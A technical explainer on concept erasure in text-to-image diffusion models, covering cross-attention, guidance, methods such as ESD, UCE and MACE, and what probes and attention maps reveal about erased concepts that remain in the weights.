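# What remains of an erased concept inside a text-to-image diffusion model: activations and attention maps after concept erasure

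## How text steers a diffusion model, and what concept erasure is supposed to remove

Concept erasure edits a trained text-to-image diffusion model so that it stops drawing a chosen thing, which may be an object, a painter's style, a celebrity's face, a logo, or a kind of content such as nudity. These models turn a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. After a successful edit, the prompt "a photo of a cat" gives a picture with no cat in it, while prompts about other things give much the same pictures as before. It is harder to tell whether the network has lost the ability to draw cats or whether the word "cat" no longer triggers it.

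The target concept is the concept an editor wants to remove. Many methods also use a substitute, called the anchor concept, and change the network so that it treats the target's name like the anchor's. For example, if the target is "cat" and the anchor is "dog", the edit aims to make the network treat the word "cat" like "dog". The original model is the network before the edit, and the erased model is the network after it.

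In their survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) distinguish concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. Erasure targets an idea, which a model may have learned from any number of images. Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes concepts are at least partly separate inside the network, so that an edit can remove one and leave related ones intact.

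### From prompt to picture

Most research on what erasure leaves behind uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Newer models produce far better images, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 has public weights and a large literature. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) still used it for their main experiments in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, which saves computation by running the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. An encoder network makes the latent, and a decoder network turns it back into pixels. The encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and stores four numbers at each remaining position, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the group that released the weights. A 512 × 512 color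 image, which contains 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 latent with 16,384.

A text encoder splits a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each. The encoder is one half of CLIP, a separately trained model that matches images with captions. Its vectors, called the conditioning, steer every later step. The latent starts as random noise. At each step, a denoising network called the U-Net takes the noisy latent, the step number and the conditioning, and estimates the noise. A fixed rule then subtracts part of that estimate from the latent. This cycle typically runs 50 times, after which the decoder converts the cleaned latent into a picture.

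The developers trained the U-Net to estimate the noise they had added to the latents of captioned pictures, minimizing the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖². Here ε is the true noise, ε_θ the network's estimate, z_t the noisy latent at step t, and c the conditioning. The network learned about cats because this helped it predict the noise on pictures of cats. Its weights contain no separate entry for "cat" to find and delete.

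The U-Net, named for its U shape, has downsampling blocks that shrink the grid of image positions, a bottleneck that works on the coarsest grid, and upsampling blocks that restore the original size. Skip connections carry detail from the downsampling blocks to the upsampling blocks. Inside the blocks, convolutional layers mix neighboring positions and self-attention layers let distant positions exchange information. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the step number enters through the convolutional (residual) blocks and the text enters through cross-attention. Another textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), describes cross-attention layers at three resolution levels.

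A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. They change with the prompt, the starting noise and the denoising step. The weights stay the same until someone edits them.

### Cross-attention

Cross-attention is the only place where the U-Net reads the prompt. Each layer has three learned matrices. One turns the activation at every image position into a query vector; the other two turn every token's text vector into a key and a value. Stacking these vectors into matrices Q, K and V, Rombach and colleagues compute

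M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = MV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ scores every image position against every token, and the division by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a position scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "photo", and those were the only tokens, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer would add 0.88 of the value vector for "cat" and 0.12 of the one for "photo" to what it already has at that position.

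The cross-attention map for "cat" is the column of M for that word, laid out over the image. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) shows such maps for Imagen, a Google model that uses the same mechanism. For pixels showing a bear, most of the attention weight was on the word "bear", and the maps already showed the picture's layout in the early steps.

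The editing method of Hertz and colleagues shows that attention maps largely determine where a word affects the image, while the values largely determine what it contributes. They recorded the maps while generating a lemon cake, then generated another kind of cake using those maps with the new prompt's values. The second image showed the new cake in the layout of the first. The separation is not complete, because when they used a bicycle's maps at every step with a prompt for a car, the result was a bicycle. Still, an erasure edit can change what "cat" contributes to the image without changing where it contributes, or the reverse.

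The U-Net reads the prompt through a small share of its weights. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) counts 19 million parameters in the cross-attention key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture as 1.4. The whole U-Net has roughly 860 million. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, generated with and without the word "car" in the prompt. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word, while self-attention helped form the car in both pictures. Some erasure methods change only the cross-attention weights and others only the rest, so two methods meant to erase the same concept can change entirely different parts of the U-Net.

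### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, the conditioning steers rather weakly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard remedy. During training the developers sometimes withhold the caption (for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 10% of the time), so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without text. During generation the network runs twice at each step, once on the prompt c and once on an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler uses

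ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

with the guidance scale s usually at 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.) The bracket is the difference that the words make, and the formula multiplies it by 7.5.

If an edit makes the estimate for "cat" equal to the estimate for the empty prompt, the bracket is zero and the sampler runs unguided, which still produces some ordinary picture. If the edit uses "dog" as its anchor, the bracket stays large and points toward dogs. Guidance also multiplies any remnant of "cat" in the conditioned estimate by 7.5, so a small difference inside the network may not stay small in the picture.

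### Why developers edit a finished model

One alternative to concept erasure is to remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. According to Gandikota and colleagues, this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and worked only in part. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 417 of version 2.0's images, compared with 796 of version 1.4's. Filtering the finished image takes little compute, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off. Editing the weights avoids retraining from scratch and adds no separate module that a user could remove.

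That last advantage holds only if the concept is really gone from the weights. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method removes the concept from the parameters and makes the weights safe to distribute. The survey by Xie and colleagues defines erasure less strictly, as suppressing a model's ability to generate a concept. Someone who only types prompts into a website may not notice the difference, but it matters a good deal to someone who has downloaded the weights and can feed the network any input and alter any layer.

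The usual tests check suppression. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests ten edited models, each with one of the ten CIFAR-10 object classes, such as cats or dogs, erased. CLIP classifies the images the models generate, and an edit succeeds if accuracy is low on the erased class and high on 200 images of each of the other nine. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) measures suppression on 100 images of the target. It also compares the original and edited models' images for 5,000 everyday captions to measure how well the edit preserved everything else. By such measures, erasure works fairly well. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that the target appeared under ordinary prompts in 96.1% of cases with the original model, 26.5% after ESD (the method of Gandikota and colleagues) and 18.5% after UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights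 by a formula.

### What the image score leaves open

One weakness of these scores is the choice of prompts. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) reviewed papers that propose erasure methods and found that most test only prompts containing the target's name. Their benchmark also includes prompts that describe the target. After "dog" was erased, a prompt that began "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" still produced a dog. Across 206 concepts, most of the five methods they tested did noticeably worse on descriptions than on names. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether erasure reaches the model's representation or only its surface. The dog image shows that the representation survived in that case, but an image without a dog wouldn't show that it had been removed, because another input might still produce one.

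The other difficulty, which better prompts would not remove, is that models with very different internals can produce the same pictures. For example, "cat" could be erased from two models in different ways. In one, the edit changes the key and value matrices so that the token "cat" yields what "dog" used to yield, but leaves every weight that shapes whiskers and ears unchanged. In the other, further training destroys the U-Net's ability to denoise pictures of cats. Neither model produces a cat when prompted for one.

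Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first kind guidance-based avoidance and the second destruction-based removal. They also explain that a diffusion model produces a coherent image even for a random string of letters, so a coherent image without a cat is equally consistent with a model that no longer knows the concept and one that avoids it. When they tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles, a classifier recognized the target in only 0.0% to 4.4% of the images, but accuracy on unrelated concepts ranged from 52.2% to 75.0%. The methods had clearly affected the network differently, but the target scores showed almost none of that difference.

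### Four meanings of "still there"

When researchers write that an erased concept is still in the model, they can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The concept may be readable, meaning that someone with access to the activations can tell that the prompt asked for a cat. The standard tool for testing this is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A researcher collects activations from many runs with "cat" and many with "dog", trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest. Because a probe does so little computation, a good score suggests that the information is already in the activation in a simple form. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained probes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to mark which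 pixels belong to the main object. At the last step, the probes' outlines matched those of a dedicated program with an average overlap score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. An activation contains so many numbers that a probe can also succeed by chance, so they repeated the test on a network with random weights, where the best score was 0.30.

Many erasure edits leave the text encoder unchanged, so the U-Net still receives different vectors for "cat" and "dog". A probe may therefore detect the word "cat" in a network that can no longer draw cats.

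A stronger claim is that the network uses the information the probe detects. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check how the picture changes. Chen and colleagues changed activations during the first five of 15 steps until the probe placed the object 90 to 120 pixels away, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The objects in the finished pictures moved too, with a median overlap of 0.69 with the shifted outline, compared with 0.46 for the baseline. This is good evidence that the original model uses its representation of where objects are. A similar experiment would be needed to show that an erased model still uses its representation of "cat", since later layers might not use a signal that a probe can still find.

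Responsiveness means that the erased model draws a cat when a researcher supplies the missing signal from outside. One way to get such a signal is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. In the version that Shi and colleagues use, the encoder computes z = TopK(ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)) for a normalized activation h. It subtracts a learned offset b_d, multiplies by a learned matrix W_e, adds another learned offset b_e, sets negative results to zero and keeps only the K largest. The decoder rebuilds the activation as W_d z + b_d, so each column of W_d is one feature and z gives the amount of each. They set K to 32 and train four times as many features as the activation has channels, so a layer with 1,280 channels gets 5,120 features, at most 32 of them active at any image position. Researchers hope that single features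 correspond to something a person would recognize, such as fur, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

To find the features associated with cats, Shi and colleagues run pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the animal. The difference in activation between the two prompts is called the concept contrast. They then add the original model's contrast to the erased model as it generates an image. They caution that if a cat reappears, the erased model may be building it from the added information, because both the features and their amounts come from the original model.

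The last meaning, which matters most to anyone distributing the weights, is that the erased model's weights are enough to draw a cat unaided. Evidence for this has to come from inputs that carry little or no information about what a cat looks like. An input that reliably leads to a cat must specify something, so the evidence is a matter of degree. The description in *EMMA* mentions a wagging tail but no snout, paws or fur, so the weights must have supplied most of the dog's appearance. An input that an optimizer has tuned against pictures of the target may carry much more information.

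These meanings can't be ranked so that satisfying a stronger one also satisfies the weaker ones. Suppose an edit redirects "cat" to "dog" perfectly. The two prompts then produce identical activations, so a probe does no better than chance and the network has no cat signal to use. Yet the weights that produced cats before the edit are all still in place. In a model that further training has wrecked, a probe may still easily separate the two words, although nothing in the network can generate a cat from either.

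## How erasure redirects a concept to a substitute

Most erasure methods replace the target concept's effect with another. Their objectives compare the erased model's response to the target's name with the original model's response to some other input.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELECT*, write the form that these methods share roughly as

minimize D(f_new(c), f_old(a)) + λ · D(f_new(p), f_old(p))

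Here c is the target's name, a is the anchor, and p is any other prompt the editor wants to keep. The response f is a noise estimate in some methods and a vector inside a cross-attention layer in others. D measures how far apart two responses are, and λ sets the weight given to preservation.

Suppose a developer left the model's weights unchanged and put a filter in front of the text encoder that replaced the word "cat" with "dog". The first term would be zero, because the new system would respond to "cat" exactly as the original responded to "dog". The second term would be zero for every prompt without the word "cat". By this measure the filter would be a perfect erasure, even though the U-Net could still draw cats as well as before.

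A real edit has to get a similar effect by changing weights. The second term penalizes damage to anything that other concepts need, and cats share fur, ears and whiskers with dogs, foxes and tigers. Destroying the model's ability to draw cats would therefore worsen the second term without improving the first. This is the main reason to expect redirection, but the effect of a particular edit also depends on which weights it may change and how well it meets the objective.

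### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the target's name. It starts from the wish to make an image less likely the better it fits the concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is the probability that the description c applies to the image x, according to the original model, and η sets the strength of the edit. Bayes' rule turns P_old(c | x) into P_old(x | c) P_old(c) / P_old(x). Taking the gradient of the logarithm then gives

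∇log P_old(x) − η [∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x)]

A diffusion model's noise estimate is such a gradient, up to sign and scale, so the same expression works as a training target:

ε_new(z, c) ← ε_old(z, ∅) − η [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but here it is subtracted. When Gandikota and colleagues multiplied this difference by ten at step 10 of 50 and decoded it, the images showed the concept's style or attributes. In each of 1,000 training updates, the model being trained partly denoises a latent while prompted with the target's name. A frozen copy of the original model then estimates the noise in that latent with and without the name, and the update moves the trained model's estimate toward the combination of these two estimates given above.

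ESD has no anchor word, but the right-hand side does the anchor's job: it is the original model's response to an empty prompt, pushed away from the target. If training succeeded exactly and left the empty-prompt estimate alone, guidance at scale s would produce

ε̃ = ε_old(z, ∅) − sη [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅)]

With s = 7.5 and η = 1, the prompt "cat" would give what the original model gives at a guidance scale of −7.5. A network that did this for every possible latent would still have to compute the cat difference to subtract it. Training covers only latents that the erased model itself produces from the target's name, so the network does not have to compute the difference for every latent. Even so, the objective does not require it to forget what a cat looks like.

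The objective also has no term for preserving other concepts. Short training at a low learning rate limits the damage to them but doesn't prevent it. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten ImageNet classes one at a time with ESD-u, a version that edits outside cross-attention. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. Raising η strengthens both the erasure and the damage to other concepts. In models with nudity erased, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in detected nudity from 83% to 92% and the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

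Erasure barely changed some concepts. After "church" was erased, a classifier still recognized 54.2% of the images as churches, compared with 73.8% before. The edit removed crosses but left the buildings, and losing a few distinctive attributes like this is hard to describe as redirection to a substitute.

### An explicit anchor

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) train the model to replace the target concept with an anchor chosen by the user. The anchor is similar to the target or includes it, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, or paintings in general for Van Gogh's. Training minimizes the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the distribution of images the original model generates for the anchor and the distribution the erased model generates for the target.

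Both models build an image through a chain of denoising steps, so the divergence is a sum over steps. Each step draws the next latent from a bell-shaped distribution centered on a value that the noise estimate determines. For two such distributions of the same width, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centers. The objective thus comes down to matching noise estimates:

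w_t ‖ε_old(z_t, a) − ε_new(z_t, c)‖²

where w_t weights the different noise levels. This is the first term of the general form, with the noise estimate as the response.

To redirect "Grumpy Cat" to the anchor concept "cat", Kumari and colleagues generate 1,000 images from 200 prompts about ordinary cats, add noise to them, and change "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. The network learns to denoise a picture of an ordinary cat the same way under either prompt. To save memory, they take the target estimate for the anchor from the current network instead of keeping a frozen copy of the original. They block the training update from changing this estimate directly, but the anchor could still drift because "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat", so they add ordinary diffusion training on the cat images to hold it in place.

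The training latents all come from pictures of the anchor. The network is never trained on a partly denoised picture of Grumpy Cat, so the objective doesn't directly constrain its output for one. In normal use the network doesn't encounter such a picture, because the first few denoising steps already head toward an ordinary cat.

A second version pairs the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with a random cat picture and trains as usual. It converged more slowly and damaged related concepts more. When Kumari and colleagues trained only the text embedding and left the U-Net unchanged, the model could still generate the target from a slightly misspelled name. Training the cross-attention matrices was more robust to misspellings.

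### A closed-form solution

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training. Their method, UCE, works on the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the U-Net's only access to the prompt. For each such matrix, UCE looks for a new W that gives the target the anchor's old output and gives every word on a preservation list its own old output:

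minimize Σ ‖Wc − W_old a‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W_old p‖²

The first sum runs over the targets, each with its anchor, and the second over the preserved words. The expression is quadratic in W, so the minimum is where the derivative is zero:

Σ (Wc − W_old a)cᵀ + Σ (Wp − W_old p)pᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms with W on one side gives the solution:

W = W_old (Σ acᵀ + Σ ppᵀ) (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

Gandikota and colleagues use "art" as the anchor for an artist's name and the empty prompt as the anchor for nudity. When a name has several tokens, they align its last token with the last token of the anchor. The edit takes less than a minute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that the method applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

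A small example shows what this does to a layer. Each text vector has three numbers, and W_old is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The target "cat" is c = (1, 0, 0) and the anchor "dog" is a = (0, 1, 0). The preservation list contains a and q = (1, 0, 1), which represents a word such as "whiskers" that shares a component with the target.

The first bracket has rows (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The second has rows (2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2). Multiplying the first bracket by this inverse gives W, which has rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1).

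| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| c, the target: (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| a, the anchor: (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| q, a preserved word: (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| c − a, the difference: (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| a word on no list: (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 1) |

"Cat" now gives exactly what "dog" gives. But q comes through unchanged, including the 1 in its first position, which is the old cat component. Later layers still receive that component whenever a prompt contains q, and if they could turn it into cat features before UCE, they still can.

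UCE does more than relabel a concept, though, because it also removes information from the layer. The old matrix had rank 3, meaning that its outputs could vary in three independent directions, and the new one has rank 2. Like any matrix that gives two words the same output, the new matrix sends the difference between "cat" and "dog" to zero, so no later layer can recover that difference from this layer's output.

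The last row of the table shows a side effect, where a word that used to carry nothing of the target now produces some of it. The edit has to keep the output for q the same while changing q's cat part to dog, so it must also change the output for the rest of q to compensate. This changes the output for any word similar to that remaining part.

In practice the formula usually needs an extra term, because the second bracket has no inverse if the listed words span fewer dimensions than the text vectors have. Novello and Tonello therefore write UCE with a penalty on moving W away from W_old, which adds a multiple of the identity to both brackets. With a penalty weight of 1, the example above sends "cat" to (0.6, 0.4, 0), which is still more cat than dog, and the matrix keeps rank 3. If all the text vectors were ten times longer, the same penalty would leave only about 2% of the cat component,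 so how fully UCE redirects a word depends on the settings as well as the objective.

How well redirection works also depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the 1.x models, a CLIP-based classifier still recognized Van Gogh's style in 86% of images after UCE had erased it. Novello and Tonello attribute this to the size of the key and value matrices, which have 340 million parameters, about 18 times as many as in version 1.5. The formula gives this explanation little support, because the factor that multiplies W_old depends only on the text vectors and the penalty. It therefore changes the target's keys and values in the same proportion whatever the size of the matrix. Style information that arrives through other words, as with q, would also account for the result, but their figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

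Large numbers of edits can also degrade ordinary images. Gandikota and colleagues found that UCE could erase 100 artists with little effect on these images, but at 500 artists, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real photographs rose from 14.5 to 72.4. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists and that erasing too many harms the visual knowledge from its original training. However, UCE changes only the key and value matrices, so the rest of the U-Net kept what it had learned, and the harm must lie in how the text influences the image.

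### How the choice of anchor affects nearby concepts

For a single target, subtracting W_old from the UCE solution gives the change that the edit makes to the output for any other word w:

change for w = W_old(a − c) · (cᵀS⁻¹w)

where S is the second bracket of the solution. The first factor is the jump from target to anchor. The second is a single number, which measures how strongly w overlaps with the target once the formula has allowed for the preserved words. Related words should therefore suffer most, and a distant anchor should make the damage worse.

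Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found a similar pattern in images. They generated 500 images for each of 25 ImageNet classes, in five groups such as dogs and musical instruments, before and after an edit. Erasing "English springer" with an empty prompt as the anchor made the model worse at generating other dog breeds. It stayed about the same on the other classes except "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model already generated poorly and almost any edit made worse.

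They then erased one class in each group with seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, as expected, since the anchor looks the same as the target. Two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for the springer, still damaged the other breeds. The best anchors were siblings of the target, such as "Clumber spaniel" for the springer or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

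Bui and colleagues used these findings to design AGE, a method that searches for an anchor during training. It favors a mixture of related concepts that differs from the target's current response and that the edit has disturbed considerably, then redirects the target there while protecting the mixture. They tested it by erasing five of ten classes at once. The kept classes were recognizable in 73.6% of AGE's images, compared with 78.0% for the original model, 41.2% for ESD and 23.4% for UCE. AGE's better preservation came with slightly weaker erasure than UCE's, as AGE suppressed the erased classes in 98.1% of images and UCE in all of them.

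Zhang and colleagues also favor siblings as anchors. They tested different anchors with SPEED, a closed-form method that restricts its edit to protect other concepts. After they erased "cat" with the empty prompt as the anchor, CLIP still recognized a cat in 85% of the images. With a general anchor such as "sky", it recognized one in 92%, so the edit had barely redirected the concept. With the sibling their method chose, it recognized none. Averaged over nine targets, the rates were 45.9% with the empty prompt, 35.6% with a general anchor and 0.5% with a sibling, while accuracy on neighboring concepts was between 91% and 93% in all three cases. However, their method also puts other siblings on the preservation list, so the choice of anchor may not explain all of the improvement.

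In both studies, anchors too close to the target erased it poorly, but the results for distant anchors are harder to reconcile. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, with ten targets and five kinds of anchor, distant anchors suppressed the target strongly and did the most damage to other concepts. This is hard to square with the many cats that survived erasure. Zhang and colleagues also moved one edited cross-attention layer at a time into the original model to see how much each contributed to the erasure. A few layers accounted for most of the erasure of celebrities, while for objects and artistic styles the effect was spread across more layers and the result depended more on the anchor.

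### Erasure without an anchor

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It raises the network's error on pictures of the target and says nothing about what the model should draw in their place. Kumari and colleagues tested a version that minimizes

max(1 − L, 0) + λ‖θ_new − θ_old‖

where L is the usual error on generated pictures of the target and θ stands for the weights. Once L reaches 1, the first part stops pushing. If L is an average over all the numbers in the latent, 1 is the error of a network that always estimates zero noise, so the aim is for the network to be no better than useless on pictures of the target. Since it uses many of the same weights for similar pictures, related concepts deteriorated as well, even with the penalty on moving the weights.

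*Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* takes a detour. This 2024 paper first fine-tunes the U-Net to be better at the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights:

θ_new = θ_old − α(θ_tuned − θ_old)

The difference in parentheses is the task vector, and α sets how much of it to subtract. This method also has no anchor. The filter that swaps "cat" for "dog" would not accomplish what either method does, because both change the network's ability to generate the target.

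In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2% after gradient ascent and 60.4% after task vectors, compared with 70.4% to 75.0% for the two versions of ESD and for UCE. In place of the target, gradient ascent and task vectors often produced one consistent alternative, while ESD produced more varied images. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the edit, the images from the first two methods moved steadily away from the originals. With ESD, this distance leveled off, which they interpreted as the model falling back to generating images as if it had no prompt.

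Lu and colleagues take this as support for their distinction between destroying a concept and avoiding it. In their account, a model with a damaged concept is still guided toward it and draws the nearest thing it can. The test works less well for methods with an explicit anchor, because a model that redirects "cat" to "dog" will also draw the same alternative every time. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can produce consistent replacements.

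### Which weights each method changes

The objective leaves open where in the network the edit takes place, and the methods differ a good deal on this.

| Method | Intended response to the target | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Empty-prompt noise estimate, pushed away from the target | Cross-attention only |
| ESD-u | The same | Everything in the U-Net except cross-attention |
| Ablating Concepts | Noise estimate for the anchor | Cross-attention keys and values, text embedding, or whole U-Net |
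| UCE | Keys and values of the anchor | Cross-attention keys and values |
| MACE | Generic keys and values for surrounding words, little attention to the target | Cross-attention keys and values |
| Task vectors | None specified | U-Net |

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a closed-form edit like UCE's with a small amount of training. The closed-form part works on the words around the target because they also carry traces of it.

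Shi and colleagues compared the weights of finished models with the original's, and the differences matched these descriptions. Only cross-attention projections differed in the ESD-x, UCE and MACE models they tested, and only the other modules differed in the ESD-u model. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who has the weights from before and after erasure can often use the same kind of comparison to work out which concept was erased.

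The ESD-x, UCE and MACE models keep the original weights in every convolution and self-attention layer. When the prompt names the target, those layers now receive different inputs, so they may not produce a picture of it even though their weights are unchanged. Finding out what they can still generate requires tests with other inputs. But if one of these models has lost the concept, the changes to cross-attention must be the cause.

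ESD-u, by contrast, keeps the original text encoder and key and value matrices, so "cat" produces exactly the same keys and values as before the edit. The redirection therefore has to happen in the U-Net layers that receive this text signal. Those layers also process prompts that never mention the target, which helps explain why the edit affects other concepts too. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' pictures lost some of the same features, whereas ESD-x removed the style mainly when the prompt contained his name. For that reason, Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in images even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

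## What cross-attention maps show after erasure

Several groups have compared cross-attention maps before and after erasure to find out what an edit changed. A layer computes its map from the queries and keys, and uses the values only afterwards. A map therefore shows where in the image a word acts, and how strongly compared with the other words, but not what the word contributes there.

### How edits to keys and values affect a map

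Suppose again that an image position scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "photo", which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If an editor gives "cat" the value vector of "dog" but keeps the key of "cat", the weights stay the same, and so does the map for "cat" in this layer. However, the layer now adds 0.88 times the "dog" vector at that position.

If the editor instead gives "cat" the key of "dog" but keeps the value of "cat", the map changes. The position might match "dog" less well and score only 1, so the weights become 0.73 for "cat" and 0.27 for "photo". The layer still adds the cat vector, but less of it. The weight for "photo" has more than doubled, although nobody edited that word, because the weights at each position must add up to 1. A change in one word's map may therefore come from an edit to a different word.

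Upman (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, describes AdaVD, a method that edits only the values. It removes each value vector's component along the direction of the target's value vector. In the simplest version, a value v becomes v − (v·u)u, where u is the unit vector in that direction. Given the same input, the layer's attention map for "cat" is identical to the original model's, even if none of the value vector for "cat" reaches the image.

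UCE changes both keys and values. If it redirects "cat" exactly to "dog" and the other words keep their keys, the map for "cat" becomes the map that "dog" would have had in the original model. This map may be sharp, but it outlines the image regions that match "dog".

These predictions apply to a single layer that receives the same input in both models, but in practice the inputs soon differ. Once an edited layer's output changes, the next layer computes different queries and therefore a different map, even if the edit changed only values. After one denoising step the latents differ too, and by the last step the two models are computing maps from different images. ESD-u leaves the query, key and value matrices of cross-attention unchanged, so it can change the maps only through the inputs to those layers.

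### Traces of the target in other words

Lu and colleagues, who developed MACE, looked at attention maps in the model before any erasure. For a prompt about a puppy, they found signs of the puppy in the maps of other words. They then replaced the text vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy.

The maps alone would be weak evidence. Another word's map could outline the puppy because that word's vector carries information about it, or because the word is relevant to that part of the picture. The replacement experiment is more convincing because the model drew a puppy without the word's own vector. However, the end marker's vector that replaced it already carried some of the meaning of "puppy", since CLIP's text encoder lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. The experiment shows that this leftover information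 can be enough to produce the target. It also explains how an edit that changes only the target's own vector could fail, although it doesn't show what any erased model contains.

MACE deals with these traces first. If the target is "airplane" and the substitute is "sky", it changes the key and value matrices so that the other words in the prompt get the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky". At this stage it leaves the key of "airplane" itself unchanged.

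A second stage weakens the target's own map. Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures of the target with the original model, mark the object in each with a segmentation program, and add noise. They then run the edited model on these noisy pictures and train small additions to the key and value matrices to minimize

Σ ‖A ⊙ mask‖²

where A is the map for one of the target's tokens and the mask keeps only the positions inside the object. A faint map for "airplane" in a MACE model is thus what the training asked for, and cannot also serve as independent evidence that the concept is gone.

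This objective constrains values much less than keys. A layer's values affect only the maps of later layers, not its own, so the last cross-attention layer's values get no training signal from the objective. The second stage may therefore reduce attention to "airplane" while leaving much of what the word's values would contribute unchanged.

### Scattered attention when erasure fails

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) has the largest comparison of cross-attention maps across methods. It covers six methods, ESD, UCE, MACE, RECE, SPM and AdvUnlearn. The 5,056 prompts combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". Each model generated four images per prompt, for a total of 20,224. When prompts named the target concept, with or without such attributes, CLIP recognized it in 92.7% of the original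 model's images. After erasure, the rate ranged from 23.1% for RECE to 34.4% for SPM.

In an unedited model, the map for an object's name is usually concentrated when the object appears in the picture and diffuse when it is missing. Saha and colleagues found the reverse after erasure. Attention to the target's name scattered across irrelevant parts of the image when an edit failed and the target still appeared, but stayed concentrated when the edit succeeded. Across the methods, they found a strong positive correlation between how often the target appeared and how widely attention spread. RECE had low values for both. In their examples with "horse" and "couch", more attention fell on the background with UCE and SPM than with the other methods.

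The sharp maps for the target's name came from images where the target was absent, which makes it harder to treat a sharp map as a sign that the target is still in the model. The attention must have been on something else. A substitute object is the obvious candidate, but a measure of spread can't show what the attention was on.

The scattered maps are harder to explain, since the object was there for the word to match. The model may have drawn the object using the traces that Lu and colleagues found in other words, while the target's own word no longer matched any particular place. If so, the maps of the other words in the prompt should outline the object in these failed cases, and this would be easy to check. Alternatively, the edits may have damaged the match between the word and the image without removing what the word contributes. A correlation between methods can't distinguish these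 explanations.

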